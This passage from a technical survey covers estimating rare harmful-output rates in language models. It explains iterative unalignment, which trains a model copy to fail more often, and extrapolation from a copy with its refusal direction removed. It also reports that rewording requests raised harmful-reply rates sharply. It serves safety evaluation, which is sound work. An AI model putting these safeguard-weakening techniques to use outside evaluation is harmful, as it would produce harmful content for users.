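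Because each estimate takes few samples, the researchers could study how much a prompt's wording affects the harm probability. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%.

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such changes, but plain sampling confirmed that many are real. In a test of 100 requests with 100 replies each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A precise failure rate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another wording of the same question.

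### Training a model to fail

Steering depends on examples of the behaviour, both to find the direction and to tune the settings. For a one-in-a-million failure, the evaluator may have none. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement with iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to fail more often:

1. Sample 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Adjust its weights to increase the average of S(x) − λR(x).
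3. Adjust λ and repeat, for 300 rounds.
4. Freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

S is a steering score that the evaluator can differentiate. R measures how far the copy has moved from the original model. At each position it adds

Σ_u q(u) ln[q(u)/p₀(u)],

where u runs over every possible next token. Each output therefore shows how the two models differ on thousands of tokens that the copy did not choose.

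The balance between S and R depends on λ. If λ is too small, the copy learns only a few of the ways of failing, so the estimate is usually too low. If λ is too large, failures stay rare. The procedure raises λ when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowers it otherwise. It first computes the effective sample size from the weights of all outputs, then uses only the weights of failing outputs once a tenth of the batch fails.

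The main tests estimated how often GPT-2 Small writes a chosen token within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, including training time. This figure comes from a detailed comparison on ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ at each length. For ten-token outputs, their method took about 4 minutes to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, compared with nearly 5 days for plain sampling.

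With 128 outputs after training, the average 95th-percentile error was still 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ would be compatible with true values from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. That precision may be enough to decide whether a failure deserves attention, but not to show that a new version of the model has halved the failure rate.

Training also makes the method inefficient for more common events. For ten-token outputs, training takes as long as generating about 46,000 plain outputs. For an event with probability p, plain sampling needs about 3/p outputs to get within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, since the sample only needs to contain one failure. The two methods take the same time when p is about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

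Events involving several tokens show a similar pattern. When "the", "was" and "people" had to appear in that order, with a probability of 10⁻⁴, iterative unalignment took more than twice as much computing time as plain sampling. When "connect" replaced "people", the probability was 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ and the method was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling. It was 11 times as efficient when "the", "was" and "connect" could appear in any order, which made the event more common and required the proposal to cover every order.

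The method had unusually good guidance in these tests because the steering score was the target token's own log-probability. Nobody has an equally direct score for an agent deleting important data. The outputs were also short, at most 50 tokens. Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion parameters, needed four times as many outputs after training as GPT-2 Small did for similarly rare events.

There is no direct comparison with the tuned steering method, which Yang and colleagues left out because it needs examples of the failure. They did train a simple steering vector with their own objective. At 50 tokens, it lost more of its advantage than the weight changes did as the accuracy requirement tightened.

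### Wu and Hilton's estimates over random prompts

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers that always output the most probable next token. They used eight distributions of random prompts and, for each, chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 65,000 forward passes, so plain sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

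The two most accurate methods used importance sampling over prompts. The simpler one keeps the tokens of the prompt independent but changes how often each appears. At position i, it draws token v with probability proportional to

p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T),

where p_i(v) is the original probability and T sets the strength of the change. The score s_i(v) is an average gradient, which estimates how much that token raises the target's logit. At T = 1, a token with a score of 2 becomes about 7.4 times as common relative to one with a score of 0.

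A proposal that samples each token independently cannot represent every pattern. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. The proposal can make matches common by giving one particular token a high probability, but it then rarely samples matches of any other token.

The second method handles such combinations. It samples prompts in proportion to p₀(x)exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit, using the gradient-guided substitutions described earlier. This amounts to tempering at a single fixed temperature. ARC reports that this method did better than the one with independent tokens on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones.

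Quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of recorded activations, came third. The last method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It was barely better than giving every target the same estimate.

When Parulekar and Liu later compared the methods without Wu and Hilton's fitted adjustment, quadratic logit decomposition ranked above importance sampling, reversing their earlier order. According to Yang and colleagues, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) made estimation in this setting more computationally efficient.

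### Forecasting from a few prompts to many

Failure rates for individual prompts also contain information about prompts that the evaluator has not tested. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If users send n independent prompts from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used it to accurately forecast the worst of the remaining 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets. Forecasting the worst prompt on a new topic would be harder.

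The formula also fails when no tested prompt exceeds τ, because the estimated F(τ) is then 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) addresses this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under broad conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three known families as the sample grows. An evaluator can therefore fit the upper tail with a modest number of prompts and extrapolate to many more.

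Suppose that among 1,000 tested prompts, 100 have failure probabilities above 10⁻⁶, ten are above 10⁻⁵ and one is above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves a tenth as many prompts. If this trend continued, one prompt in a million would fail more than 10% of the time, and a sample of a million prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. About 60% of all failures would come from prompts with failure probabilities above 10⁻⁴, and the evaluator has tested only one of those.

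The forecast depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones and on the fitted tail keeping its shape. To test the shape, the evaluator can fit the tail to 100 of the prompts, forecast the worst of the other 900, and repeat with different random splits. To test whether use has changed, the evaluator can fit the tail to one month's prompts and forecast the worst of a later month's. Neither test would reveal a trigger phrase that occurs once in ten million prompts and always causes a failure.

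Measuring each prompt's failure probability also takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues instead used the model's probability of writing a specific text, which can miss other harmful replies. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing this measure with their importance-sampling estimates.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the company Goodfire, extrapolate from a less safe version of the same model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, they use Qwen 3 4B and a copy without its refusal direction. At every token, they combine the two models' logits as

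α × (original logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe logit).

At α = 0 this is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. They lower α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05 until at least five of ten replies comply with a harmful request. They then raise α again, sampling up to 100 replies at each step, and stop when none comply. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

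A simple case shows why a straight line is plausible. If the outcome depends on a choice between one complying token and one refusing token, the log-odds of complying change exactly linearly with α. When compliance is rare, its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal. A real reply involves many choices, so the straight line is an empirical assumption there.

The assumption can fail badly when failures have two causes. Suppose one cause gives a rate of 30% at α = 0.5 and falls tenfold with every increase of 0.1, reaching 3 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1. A second cause is unrelated to refusal and gives a constant rate of 10⁻⁴. Near α = 0.5 the second cause adds too little to detect, so the line predicts a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1, when the true rate is about 34 times higher.

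Sampling error in the extrapolated rate also grows with the distance from the fitted points to α = 1. If the evaluator fitted the line to 100 replies at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.6, with failure rates of 30% and 3%, one standard error in the extrapolated rate would be roughly a factor of 18. Stopping at the first batch with no failures biases the estimate upward. At α = 0.7, where the true rate is 0.3%, a batch of 100 replies enters the fit only if it contains a failure, and its measured rate is then at least 1%.

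The reported saving of up to 30 times concerns ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 attempts, and predicted which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. They scored the predictions by the chance that a prompt that succeeds ranks above one that does not. This score depends only on the order of the prompts, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared against sampled directly from the less safe copy, without the mixing and switching that make long outputs manageable.

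An evaluator can test the line by leaving out the lowest measured rates and predicting them from the higher ones. For prompts with failure rates above about 10⁻⁴, the evaluator can also compare the line's prediction directly with plain sampling at α = 1. The combined model's token probabilities are known at every α, so the evaluator can check the prediction with importance weights too. Replies sampled at α = 0.8, for example, need less correction than replies from the less safe copy.

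### Choosing a method

The probability ranges in the table are rough because most of the tests behind them used small models or short outputs. When several rows apply, the evaluator can run two methods with different weaknesses and compare the results. For text, the evaluator should first test any method on events of known probability.

| Failure probability | Access to the system | Output length | Graded score | Method to try |
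|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | Any | Any | Not needed | Plain sampling |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Weights and examples of the failure | One reply | Not needed | Importance sampling from a steered model |
| Below 10⁻⁵ | Weights | Up to about 50 tokens | Differentiable steering score | Iterative unalignment |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | Simulator with continuous inputs | Not applicable | For finished runs | Adaptive tempering with bridge sampling |
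| Below 10⁻⁴ | Can continue a partial reply | Up to about 100 tokens | For finished text | Tempering with an adaptive schedule |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | Can continue a partial reply | Long enough for early signs of failure | For unfinished text | Weighted ensemble |
| Below 10⁻⁵, over random prompts | Final activations and output weights | One token | Gap between logits | Activation splitting |
| Below 10⁻³ | Logits of the model and a less safe version | One reply | Not needed | Extrapolation between models, mainly to rank prompts |
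| Below 10⁻³ | Complete replies only | Any | Cannot be used to steer | Plain sampling, with an upper bound if nothing fails |
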